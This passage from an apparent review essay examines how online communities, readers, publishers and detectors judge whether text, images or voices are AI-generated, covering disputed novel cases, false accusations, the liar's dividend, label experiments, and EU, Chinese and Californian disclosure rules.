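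Elmas found 898 guess posts, but only 37% of the posters had submitted an answer. Of these posts, 285 had both an answer and a score. If any score above one half counts as a verdict of "AI", the community was right about 206 of the 285, or 72.3%. Calling everything real would have been right 58% of the time.

The community wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real items (33%) as AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items (20%). With "human" as the signal, as before, that gives a d′ of about 1.27 and a c of about +0.20. The positive c means the forum leans towards "AI", whereas participants in most experiments leaned towards "real". Truth-default theory would predict this, since people usually come to a forum called RealOrAI because they are already suspicious. Members wrongly flagged real videos about as often as real photographs (8 of 23 and 34 of 105), but missed only 3 of the 21 AI videos.

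These figures describe enthusiasts judging hard cases, because members choose to join and a real item makes a good challenge only if it looks a little fake. The "known" answer also rests on the poster's word, and posters who reply may differ from the majority who don't. Help posts are closer to what people face in daily life, but nobody has an independent answer to check them against.

### A year of growing suspicion

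The odds that the community would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month (p = 0.007). Members also seemed to get better at catching AI items, at nearly the same pace (p = 0.056). The two changes roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not fall reliably (p = 0.22), although the paper's introduction reports a decline.

The community has probably become more suspicious, while its skill has stayed much the same. The data don't show why. Generators may have improved, members' habits may have shifted, or posters may have started choosing stranger real items.

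### The reasons members give

The forum's rules require anyone who calls an item AI to explain why. Elmas used language models to sort 10,745 comments that gave a reason into categories, and a comment could fall into more than one. From February 2026 the bot also published a short summary of the arguments in each thread, and Elmas sorted 821 of these summaries in the same way.

| Kind of reason | Share of comments | How often those comments concluded "AI" | Share of summaries |
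|---|---|---|---|
| How the item looks or sounds | 70.5% | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Whether the scene is plausible | 20.7% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Whether details stay the same between frames or images | 10.4% | 48.3% | 13.4% |
| Knowledge of AI tools and their faults | 8.1% | 37.8% | 11.4% |
| The commenter's own expertise in the subject | 4.4% | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| Tracing the source | 3.9% | 31.7% | 20.6% |

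Elmas concludes that people rely on easy cues and neglect reliable ones. Saying that the hands look wrong takes no effort, while a reverse image search takes some. That is plausible, but the study counted how often each kind of reason led to a verdict of "AI", not how often the verdict was right, so it did not measure which cues are reliable. The best argument for tracing a source, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that finding the same photograph in a newspaper from before image generators existed shows that no generator made it, however odd it looks.

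The low figure for source-tracing may also reflect the rules, since a link to the original would give away the answer to a guess post. Members may feel that looking up the original spoils the game.

Source-tracing appeared in 20.6% of summaries and 3.9% of comments, making it about five times as common in summaries. (Elmas's figure of 4.3 times is the size of the increase.) Elmas thinks discussion works as a filter, where one member finds the original and the whole thread follows. Part of the rise occurs because a summary covers many comments. If each comment has a 3.9% chance of citing a source, six independent comments have a 21% chance of containing at least one citation. But the summaries mentioned appearance no more often than single comments did, so they were not just repeating everything. The comparison is also uneven, because 94% of the summaries covered help posts, where members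 can post sources freely.

Members of a thread can read earlier comments before writing their own. If they follow confident claims about a source, they will follow false ones too. Elmas could not measure how much members copied each other.

Having more people give reasons seemed to help only when at least four did. When three commenters gave a clear verdict with a reason, their majority was right on nine of 20 posts, and nine of the 11 errors were real items they called AI. With four or more such commenters, the majority was right on 85% of 27 posts. These samples are small, and posts that attract many reasons may be easier to judge.

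*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) examined Community Notes, which users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts, and found that some notes cite replies from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence that a post is synthetic. In Tan's test, general-purpose models never mistook a photograph for an AI image but missed more than half of the AI images. If the chatbots people consult perform similarly, their replies deserve some weight when they call an image fake but very little when they call it real.

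### How much a flag is worth

How much anyone should trust a flag depends on how common AI items are where the community is looking. Let π be the base rate, r the share of AI items that the community flags, and f the share of real items that it flags. The probability that a flagged item really is AI is then:

P(AI | flagged) = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The numerator counts the AI items that the community flags, and the denominator counts everything it flags. For r/RealOrAI, r is 0.798 and f is 0.331. The table applies these rates to sets of 1,000 items that contain different numbers of AI items. The second row uses the same share of AI items as Elmas's sample, 42%.

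| AI items per 1,000 | AI items flagged | Real items flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 399 | 166 | 71% |
| 418 | 334 | 193 | 63% |
| 100 | 80 | 298 | 21% |
| 10 | 8 | 328 | 2% |

The judges are equally good in every row. When one item in ten is AI, nearly four in five flags land on human work because there is so much more of it. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if AI items make up more than f/(r + f) of the total, which is about 29%.

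People learn more from the absence of a flag. When one item in ten is AI-generated, an item that the community accepts has a 97% chance of being real, up from 90% before anyone looked at it.

Ordinary photographs would probably draw fewer false alarms than the ones members choose as challenges, so the false-alarm rate, f, may be lower elsewhere. It would have to be much lower to make a flag safe to act on. If one item in ten is AI and a community catches 80% of the AI items, it can wrongly flag no more than about 1% of the real ones if nine in ten of its flags are to be right.

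### Readers who accuse books

Members of r/RealOrAI are asked whether something is AI-generated, but nobody asks Amazon reviewers who wrote a book, so their accusations show what makes readers suspicious without a prompt. In Dibia's study, 38 of the 863 critical reviews (4.4%) seemed to allege AI authorship, though on a closer reading two of these contained nothing about AI.

Dibia had two language models sort the other 36 by the main evidence they gave. Eight pointed to the prose style, seven pointed to shallow content, and seven gave no evidence. Four complained of poor writing. Another four had noticed AI output in the book itself, such as a figure in a colouring book with leaves growing out of its head. Three thought the author did not exist, two cited factual errors, and one said the book didn't read like the author's other work.

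At least two of the accusations were wrong, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The reviewers who cited bad grammar also disagreed with Russell's experienced readers, who took flawless grammar as a sign of AI.

A book's subject seems to influence what readers blame for its faults. Among reviewers who complained strongly that a book was shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Some of these suspicions may still be right, since reviewers suspected self-published books more often, and those books may be more likely to contain AI text. But nobody knows which books AI helped to write.

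The base rate for books could be high. Dibia cites one estimate that more than half of new titles released in 2025 contained some AI text. If so, a reader as accurate as r/RealOrAI would be right about seven times in ten when accusing a new title chosen at random. Bestseller lists have a different mix, though, with many older books and books from established publishers.

Dibia suggests giving weight to an accusation only when several reviewers make it independently and cite something concrete. Eight books drew two or more accusations, and reviewers of four of these cited evidence such as an invented author or AI-made pictures. Dibia's rule is sensible, but the second accuser may have got the idea from the first, since reviewers can read each other's reviews and Amazon puts those that readers found most helpful at the top.

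Accusations of AI authorship did not seem to hurt a book's rank on the bestseller lists, but the study included only books that had already reached those lists. The most accused book averaged 4.1 stars, although nine of its 18 critical reviews said that AI had written it.

### Art forums

In communities where members post their own pictures, accusing someone of using AI can mean accusing them of breaking the rules. Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, studied 57 art forums on Reddit up to the end of 2023. They used a language model to find posts where the poster said AI had made the picture, and posts where a commenter said so.

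Posts with an admission or accusation of AI use made up only 0.49% of image posts in 2022 and 2023. Admissions peaked in August 2022 and then fell, while accusations rose from about the same month and stayed high for longer. Posters may have used AI less, or they may have stopped admitting it as attitudes hardened. The researchers did not try to establish which pictures were AI. If about 1% were, accusations with r/RealOrAI's error rates would have been right about one time in 50.

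About 20% of the accused posts drew their first accusation within an hour of going up. In forums that ban AI images, about 40% of first accusations came within an hour of the post's first comment, compared with under 30% in forums with no rule about AI.

Accusing comments also became more negative. Between early and late 2023, the negative share rose from 28% to 51% in forums with no rule, but only from 39% to 42% in forums with a ban. Matatov and colleagues suggest that a clear ban may have kept such arguments under better control, or that norms shifted in the forums without one.

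They also noticed that accused posts had more comments and upvotes than others, and jokingly proposed "Botwin's Law": the more attention a picture gets, the more likely someone is to suspect AI. This can happen even if individual viewers don't become more suspicious. If one viewer in 1,000 wrongly takes a drawing for AI and says so, a drawing with ten viewers has a 1% chance of an accusation, and one with 1,000 viewers has a 63% chance. An artist's success therefore raises the risk of a false accusation even if the average viewer is nearly always right.

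In interviews reported in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), queer artists said that public call-outs enforce a strong stigma against AI use, and that some people rely on rules of thumb when they accuse others of using it. *But Can You Draw It Live* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) describes how some Chinese communities where people commission drawings now settle disputes over such accusations by having the artist draw live.

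### When communities stop giving reasons

Wikipedia's editors can place a notice on any article they think AI wrote. Morgenstern and colleagues collected 11,882 of these notices from October 2024 to September 2026, and more than three quarters date from the last ten months. The rise could reflect more AI text, more suspicion, or both.

Editors changed how they justified the notices. In December 2025, roughly 80% of the stated reasons mentioned a feature of the text, such as its wording or layout. By September 2026 under 20% did, and more than 80% cited an outside authority, most often a noticeboard run by the volunteers who clean up AI text. Three editors placed about 70% of all the notices, but the others made the same change about two months later.

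A link to a noticeboard doesn't show the article's author what looked wrong. It may still rest on better evidence than a list of suspicious words, for example if editors there have already caught the same account adding AI text elsewhere. Some of the reasons editors gave were easy to check, such as invented references, ISBNs with invalid check digits, and leftover text from the conversation with the chatbot. The researchers did not test how often the notices were right.

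*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined code contributions that volunteer maintainers of free software had rejected as "slop", meaning careless AI output. Most of these rejections also came without an explanation, and the reasons given ranged from code that failed to build to "looks AI to me". Some of the rejected work may have come from human beginners.

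Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, studied 25 million comments on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News from 2023 to 2026, and found that a growing share of accusations of AI use included an insulting label. The paper describes this as a shift from detecting AI to social gatekeeping. It also reports that features of language did not reliably separate AI comments from human ones.

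When communities write down their cues, they can make them less useful. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of signs of AI writing, and a free tool called Humanizer uses it to remove those signs from text. By November 2026, more than 63,400 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the tool. Someone who wants to pass off AI text as human can run it through Humanizer in moments, while a person who naturally writes with the listed habits has no reason to.

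## People accused of passing off machine work

Someone accused in an online forum usually loses only an argument, but an author can lose a book contract. In 2026 several novelists lost deals or prize nominations after someone suspected that AI had written their books. These cases show how an accusation does harm, but not how often, because journalists follow the cases with a lot of money at stake and rarely hear about a manuscript that an editor quietly turned down. The three best-known cases are unresolved, and all three novelists deny that AI wrote their books, so their cases can't count as examples of human work mistaken for machine output, or of the reverse.

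### Three disputed novels

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for April 2026. By then readers had been complaining for months about its odd metaphors and repetitive phrasing, according to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*, which summarises the reporting in *The New York Times*. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram, tested the book and said that 78% of it appeared to be AI-generated. The newspaper also ran several detectors and listed suspicious features, including gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and frequent groups of three.

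Hachette cancelled the American edition in March, shortly after the newspaper approached it with this evidence, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026). It also stopped selling the book in Britain. Ballard says she did not write the novel with AI, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used AI. In November she was pursuing legal action, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report.

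The stylistic evidence is hard to weigh. Russell's experienced readers also took groups of three as a sign of AI, but people wrote that way long before language models did. Melodramatic adjectives are common in horror. Readers also complained about a lack of depth, but reviewers dislike that in many books, and Dibia found that some reviewers simply call it AI.

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at a university in Dallas, attracted fourteen bidders for his first novel, a crime story called *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Macmillan's Minotaur imprint won with a two-book deal reportedly worth between $2 million and $4 million. At the end of July 2026 his agents, Europa Content, withdrew the book. According to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), an editor had raised questions, the agents went back to Falade, and they say that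 parts of his account changed. They told publishers that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", but did not claim that AI had written it.

Falade denies using AI to write the book. He says he used it for research, including asking a model on his own computer about the chemistry of disposing of a body. The agents say they checked with him about AI before the sale, but he says nobody asked. In his defence he offers time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages (SmarterArticles, *Guilty Until Proven Human*, 2026). He has hired a lawyer and still intends to publish the book.

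Europa ran no detector, because Falade's explanation had seemed credible at the time. Some trade publications put the manuscript through Pangram, and Falade says that a journalist submitted it to detection software without his consent. The resulting report counted 18 "not X, but Y" constructions and 46 em dashes. If that count covers a whole novel of about 80,000 words, the rate is about one em dash every 1,700 words. The human essays in Freeburg's study averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words, which would be more than 250 in a book of that length, so a total of 46 would not be suspicious.

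Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents gave up a commission of at least $300,000. That suggests their doubts were serious, but doesn't show they were right. In the United States, purely AI-generated text does not qualify for copyright, so a publisher could pay millions for a book that anyone may copy. Agents also need publishers to trust what they sell. They could therefore reasonably drop a manuscript they thought was probably human, because even a modest chance of being wrong was too great a financial risk.

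The third dispute began in France on 21 September 2026, when *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien won the Fnac bookshop chain's novel prize. The book, which draws on his life, follows a man who flees Haiti for Canada. Kahl (2026) traces the affair in *The Author Who Never Used AI*. On the day of the prize, an anonymous account on X reported that Pangram attributed almost all of the text to a machine. The essayist Samuel Fitoussi soon said the account was his. The Montreal newspaper *La Presse* ran the whole novel through Pangram and got 94%.

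On 25 September the academy that awards the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, dropped the novel from its longlist. It said that credible researchers and journalists thought AI had "in all likelihood very largely" produced the text. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* reports that detectors disagreed about the book. The academy also cited plagiarism. Journalists had found that a 2013 newspaper column by Orélien was almost entirely a translation of someone else's article, and that an earlier novella borrowed phrases from a 1960 book. He admitted the plagiarism and apologised. It made his denials that AI wrote the novel harder to believe, though it doesn't show whether they were true.

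Orélien said that he had used software to check things like foreign idioms and that no sentence in the book came from a machine. He promised a file of proof but stopped compiling it in mid-October, after weeks of what he described as threats and racist harassment.

Thélyson Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, had stood by him, but on 21 October it announced that an outside expert had found AI tags in the metadata (the hidden information stored with a file) of some working versions of the manuscript. According to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), Boréal said these findings pointed to AI in the writing process, although Orélien had repeatedly assured it otherwise. Boréal will not reprint the novel or publish him again. Orélien still denies the accusation and says he will offer no more evidence. The Prix Médicis has also dropped the book, and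 Fnac says it will re-examine its award.

Metadata is better evidence than a detector score because it concerns how someone made the file, not how the prose reads. Some outlets still overstated what it showed. Euronews' *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) reported that the publisher, Boréal, had announced that AI was used to write the novel. But Boréal said it did not know how much AI was used and would probably never know.

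### Generating a book and editing one

Much of the argument in these cases is about what "using AI" means. An author can have a chatbot look up facts, correct grammar, rewrite whole paragraphs, or write the book. People who say "she used AI" may mean any of these, but readers tend to assume she had it write the book.

Ballard's account depends on the difference between a language model editing her story and writing it. If an editor put her text through a model, the published version could contain a lot of machine-like prose even though she had written the story. A story written by a model could get a similar score, so a figure of 78% doesn't settle which happened. Results from university essays also suggest that detectors may overstate light use of AI. A tag in a file doesn't show whether a model corrected a comma or generated a chapter.

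Publishers' standards vary as well. Europa told publishers that Falade had assured it AI had played no part in "the writing or editorial process", which would rule out machine editing but perhaps not research. A commentator interviewed in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) would allow spelling and grammar checks, outlining and research if the author discloses them. He would object to asking a system for ideas, because that gives it some authority over the creative work. If an author counts only generated text as AI use and an agent counts any involvement, both could answer honestly and still contradict each other.

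### Accusations that proved wrong

Some accusations end with a clear answer. In 2023, *Rolling Stone* reported that Turnitin's detector had flagged a summary of a Supreme Court case by Louise Stivers, a student at the University of California, Davis, as machine-written. She showed the university time-stamped drafts, and it cleared her after more than two weeks. She still expected to have to mention the investigation when she applied to law schools.

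In the same year, a photography shop in Sydney disqualified a picture from its competition because the judges suspected it was AI-generated. *The Guardian* reported that Suzi Dougherty had taken it on her phone. It showed her teenage son beside two mannequins at a Gucci exhibition, and the poses and clothes gave it the polished, strange look that people now associate with image generators. Roca's players also mistook the photograph of American troops in Afghanistan for AI output.

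A work's date can clear its author without any argument about style. When the novelist Bryan Perro ran a book he had published in 2006 through a detector during the Orélien affair, it scored 73%. The blogger Anne R. Allen received two emails claiming that a scan had found everything she had written to be AI-generated and offering to "clean up" her work for a large fee. The Productive Indie Fiction Writer's *The New AI Detection Scam Targeting Authors* (2026) explains that about 99% of her work was older than modern generative AI. The emails were a swindle, exploiting the same fear that drives the real disputes. Allen could dismiss the claim because of her dates, but somebody who started writing in 2024 would not have that defence.

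### Proving a negative

The disputes and the cleared cases begin in much the same way. Someone finds a text or picture suspicious, or software gives it a high score, and the accused person has to explain. The harm can begin before anyone shows how the work was made. Falade, for example, lost his deal when his agents were no longer sure how he had made his work.

Nothing in a finished text can prove that a person wrote it, because a language model could in principle produce any sentence a person can. Accusers can sometimes show that a writer did use AI, however. In January 2026, *The New York Times* published a book review by Alex Preston, and a reader noticed that it repeated phrases and whole paragraphs from a review in *The Guardian*. Preston admitted using AI, and the newspaper dropped him, according to the University of Melbourne's *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*.

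Authors therefore have to rely on records from outside the text, and these do not always help. In November 2026 the literary agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, from submission. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the case began when a British publisher's Pangram scan suggested the book might be AI-generated. In a letter that Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, O'Keefe told colleagues that Mertens had given her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but that there was now a "significant question-mark" over the novel. Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the book when two other detectors had not. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports Mertens's statement that she wrote it herself. The foreign deals already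 agreed, including a two-book deal in Germany, are reportedly being undone.

How far to trust a Pangram flag depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human work, and nobody outside the company knows that rate well. Pangram claims that it is 0.01% for creative writing. The detector flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, which is consistent with that claim but also with a rate of up to about 0.6%. If 5% of the novels agents receive are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of them, about one flagged author in 475 would be innocent at the claimed rate, and about one in nine at 0.6%. Perro's result is only one book, but it is a reason not to assume that the lower rate holds for French fiction.

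Editors who judge by ear have less evidence. SmarterArticles describes an experiment in which Suvanto and colleagues showed 119 people pairs of short excerpts, one from a detective novel by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers and the other a rewrite of it by GPT-4.1. Participants had 90 seconds for each set of five pairs and told the two apart correctly 297 times out of 595, or 49.9%. Simple statistical programs trained on the same material scored between 93% and 98%. The blog goes too far in applying this result to professional editors, since it doesn't say that the participants were editors, and an editor reads much more than a hundred words. Still, suspicion about a page is too weak a reason to end someone's contract.

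### Who is accused

Falade and Orélien, who are both Black, think race played a part. Falade said people seem to assume a Black writer could not have produced work that attracts so much attention. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) adds in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It* that publishers use AI for marketing copy and rejection letters while demanding proof of human work from writers. Suspicion also fell on the Commonwealth Short Story Prize in the spring, which led Global Voices to ask what such allegations mean for Caribbean writers.

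Kahl is more cautious. In Kahl's view, the harassment that Orélien describes was racist whether or not the accusation was true, but it is harder to tell whether race had anything to do with the first suspicion. The account that accused Orélien said it had found two other authors who used AI, but nobody has published their names, so his case cannot be compared with theirs. Kahl also notes that nobody has shown that Pangram misclassifies Haitian French.

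Surveys are a better guide to who is accused more often than a handful of famous disputes, which leave out everyone whose accusation never made the news. In 2024 Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, asked roughly a thousand teenagers whether a teacher had ever wrongly flagged their work as AI. Twenty per cent of Black teenagers said yes, compared with 7% of White and 10% of Latino ones. Some of them may have used AI and denied it, and the survey doesn't show whether teachers or software started the accusations, but a gap that large would still need explaining. It fits studies in which detectors flagged non-native writers and posts from autism forums more often than others, although those studies tested software rather than teachers.

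Falade, Orélien and Mertens were all selling a first novel, so a doubtful editor had no earlier novels to compare it with. All three cases may involve first novels partly because a large sum for an unknown author makes a good news story.

The fear of being accused also affects people who never have been. In a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 53% of undergraduates said fear of being accused of cheating put them off using AI. That fear may stop some cheating, but it probably stops permitted uses too. The novelist Andrea Bartz told WIRED of writers who had received many bad reviews because their books "read like AI". Her next novel contains invented chatbot conversations that imitate a language model, and she now worries that a detector will flag them.

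Some people have been pressed to change their style. In December 2022, moderators of Reddit's main art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran over a painting they took for AI work. *Vice* reported that Moran offered to send the layered working file. A moderator replied that the picture looked so much like AI that it made no difference who had painted it, and advised Moran to find another style. An artist who follows such advice gives up part of their own style because a machine has learned to copy it, and a later model may copy the new style too.

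### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Doubt about what is real also helps people with something to hide. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend in 2019. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly claim that it is fake.

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd meeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated and that nobody had been there. Thousands of people had attended, and news agencies had their own pictures and video. Hany Farid, who ran the early face experiments with Nightingale, analysed the photograph and found no sign of manipulation. The claim was easy to disprove because so many people had seen the crowd, but a similar claim about a recording of a private conversation would be harder to disprove.

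In 2023, Tesla's lawyers, defending the company in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash, declined to confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded statements about the company's driving software. They argued that public figures like him are the subject of many deepfakes. Reuters reported that the judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read a report or watched a video about a real political scandal. Some then saw the politician call the story misinformation, while others saw an apology or no response. Among participants who had read about the scandal, the false claim raised support for the politician, including among people from the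 other party, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent. It had little effect on those who had watched a video. The data date from 2020 to 2022, when few people had seen a convincing generated video, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

Warnings about fakes can add to the problem. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes before showing them political videos did not make them better at identifying the manipulated ones, but made them more likely to think any video was fake, including the real ones. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British people a deepfake of Barack Obama and found that it left many uncertain rather than deceived, and that those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

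Lavan's listeners reacted similarly without any warning, accepting fewer real voices as real when the clones around them were good. That doubt helps a politician who disowns a genuine recording, but it hurts an honest speaker whose voice has been faked, because both make the same denial.

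## Labels and disclosure rules

The case for disclosure is that whoever generates an image or a voice knows where it came from, while the people who see or hear it often have to guess. If listeners cannot tell a cloned voice from a real speaker, and markers cannot tell GPT-4's exam scripts from students', then the person or company that used the AI should say so. Disclosure takes little effort, and a true label stays true however good the generators become. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) support disclosure partly because users find it increasingly hard to tell where content came from and whether it is true. In an article translated by Geopolitechs as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a Chinese regulator also argues for labels, starting from Turing's imitation game.

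In the lens model, a label is a cue that the maker adds on purpose, and a true label is almost perfectly valid. It helps only if makers comply, viewers see it, and they draw the right conclusion from it. Most experiments skip the first two conditions by using a label that everyone can see.

### The same item with and without a label

Experimenters usually show different people the same item under different labels, so any difference in their answers comes from the label. In Porter and Machery's study, for instance, readers rated poems lower when they believed AI had written them.

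AI labels also affect how people judge factual text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a probability sample of British adults, meaning that they were invited at random. Half saw an article labelled as AI-generated and half saw it without a label. Those who saw the label judged the article less accurate, but the label had only limited other effects. Some earlier experiments had also found that AI labels lowered judgements of accuracy or quality, while others had found no significant difference. The researchers thought the results might have differed partly because those experiments relied on survey volunteers, who may not react to AI as the wider public does.

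Part of the penalty comes from what readers take the label to mean. Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered trust even in headlines that were true or written by people, because readers assumed that AI had done the whole job (summarised in *Unspectacular Feed*, 2026, and *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025). A newspaper that labels an article because a model rewrote one paragraph may therefore lead readers to think a model wrote all of it. The dispute over Ballard's novel involves the same confusion.

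Explaining why an image was generated can soften people's reaction to it. In a study by Li and Lu, also described in *Unspectacular Feed*, people responded better to a generated news image when the publisher said it was meant to protect someone's privacy than when the publisher mentioned saving money or gave a plain disclaimer. They still trusted the publisher less than when it used a photograph.

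The penalty also depends on what other work people think they are seeing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed that the set contained both kinds, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. A labelling law creates this situation, since people who see labels on some items will know that the feed is mixed.

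Most experiments of this type use only human work, so they show directly how a false AI label harms the reception of a human author's work, but not how a false label compares with a true one. Participants in a study by Rae had more negative feelings towards a text's creator when they believed that AI was involved, so a false label may also harm how people see the author.

Chen and colleagues cite research in which viewers rated a work without knowing who made it, then lowered their ratings after learning that AI had made it. They suggest that labels may change people's choices most for works that people liked and thought a person had made. Their data don't include sales, so the study can't show whether labels would help human artists earn more.

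### Labels and persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

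*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several other experiments that found labels had an effect. In one, people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a person, particularly an expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages from GPT-3 more when they carried an AI label than when they seemed to come from a health authority. A third found almost no penalty when the messages matched the reader's personality.

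These results conflict less than they seem to, because calling an argument unpersuasive is a judgement about the argument, while the experiment with 1,601 people measured whether readers changed their minds about the policy. In one of the reviewed studies, participants who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source was less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

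A voter who reads a labelled message learns something about where it came from, but the message may still persuade them. This is an objection to laws that present labels as a defence against manipulation, though less of one if the aim is only to let people know what they are reading.

### What happens to the items without a label

Labelling some items changes how people see the rest. In research on warnings on disputed news, people found headlines without a warning more credible once other headlines carried one. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, it persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

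Labels on AI-generated images can mislead people about which claims are true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* points out that an earlier experiment on AI labels left out harmless posts with generated images and false posts with human-made ones. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment that included both. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with generated images, as intended, but also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

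The participants treated a label about how a picture was made as a judgment on whether the post was true. A genuine photograph of a flood in one country can illustrate a false story about another country, and it won't carry an AI label.

Labels might cause less confusion if they were worded differently. Researchers distinguish process-based labels, which state how an item was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises a study in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. A bare AI label had little effect on whether people meant to share or react to the posts, but harm-based labels reduced those intentions more. People also read "deepfake" and "manipulated" as accusations of deliberate deceit, but "AI generated" as a description. Legislators have mostly chosen process-based labels, which are much easier to apply because no one has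 to decide whether an item misleads.

### The rules in force

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, and that deadline has passed. China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was amended in 2025 and again this autumn. The table lists the main duties, with California's as they stood before the autumn changes.

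| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Companies that supply AI systems, and people or bodies that use them professionally | Companies that supply AI services, platforms, and users who post | Companies that supply generators; large platforms from 2027 |
| What counts | Conversations with AI; synthetic media and text (hidden mark); deepfakes and text on public matters (visible label) | Synthetic text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Synthetic images, audio and video, but not text |
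| Edited or artistic work | No mark for routine editing; a lighter label for evident art, satire and fiction | No stated exception | Exempts services offering only professionally made games, television, film or similar |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Whatever other Chinese laws provide | $5,000 per violation, counted again each day |

The EU splits disclosure duties between providers and deployers. A provider, a company that supplies an AI system under its own name, must make sure people know they are talking to a machine unless that is obvious. It must also put a machine-readable mark in the system's output and offer a way to detect the mark. A deployer, anyone who uses an AI system professionally, must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes and on AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A deployer cannot rely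 on the provider's hidden mark for this, because people would need software to find it.

The AI Act's definition of "deepfake" refers to content that resembles "existing" people, places or events, but the European Commission also includes anyone who could plausibly exist. A StyleGAN2 face that belongs to nobody would therefore need a label in an advertisement where viewers would take it for a real customer. A flying sphinx would not need one, because viewers know it could not exist. The maker also has to consider children and older people in the likely audience, who may be easier to fool than the average viewer.

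Article 50 has several exceptions that affect disputes over authorship. Correcting grammar, polishing style slightly or translating a text counts as routine editing and needs no mark, but a paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning does. A newspaper can publish AI text without a label if a competent person has checked its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fantasy novels need no visible label because they do not inform the public, although the system that wrote one should still have marked the text. For the same reason, Article 50 would not have required anyone to tell readers that a horror novel was written by AI.

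Private individuals are also exempt from the deployer's duty, even when they post deepfakes on social media. Platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either, and the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Under a narrow research exemption, a team that builds a talking system solely to test whether people can tell it from a human does not have to disclose that the system is a machine.

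Smaller companies face whichever of the two maximum fines is lower. Providers and deployers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (Jones Day, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, 2026). Deployers can use an optional EU icon (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

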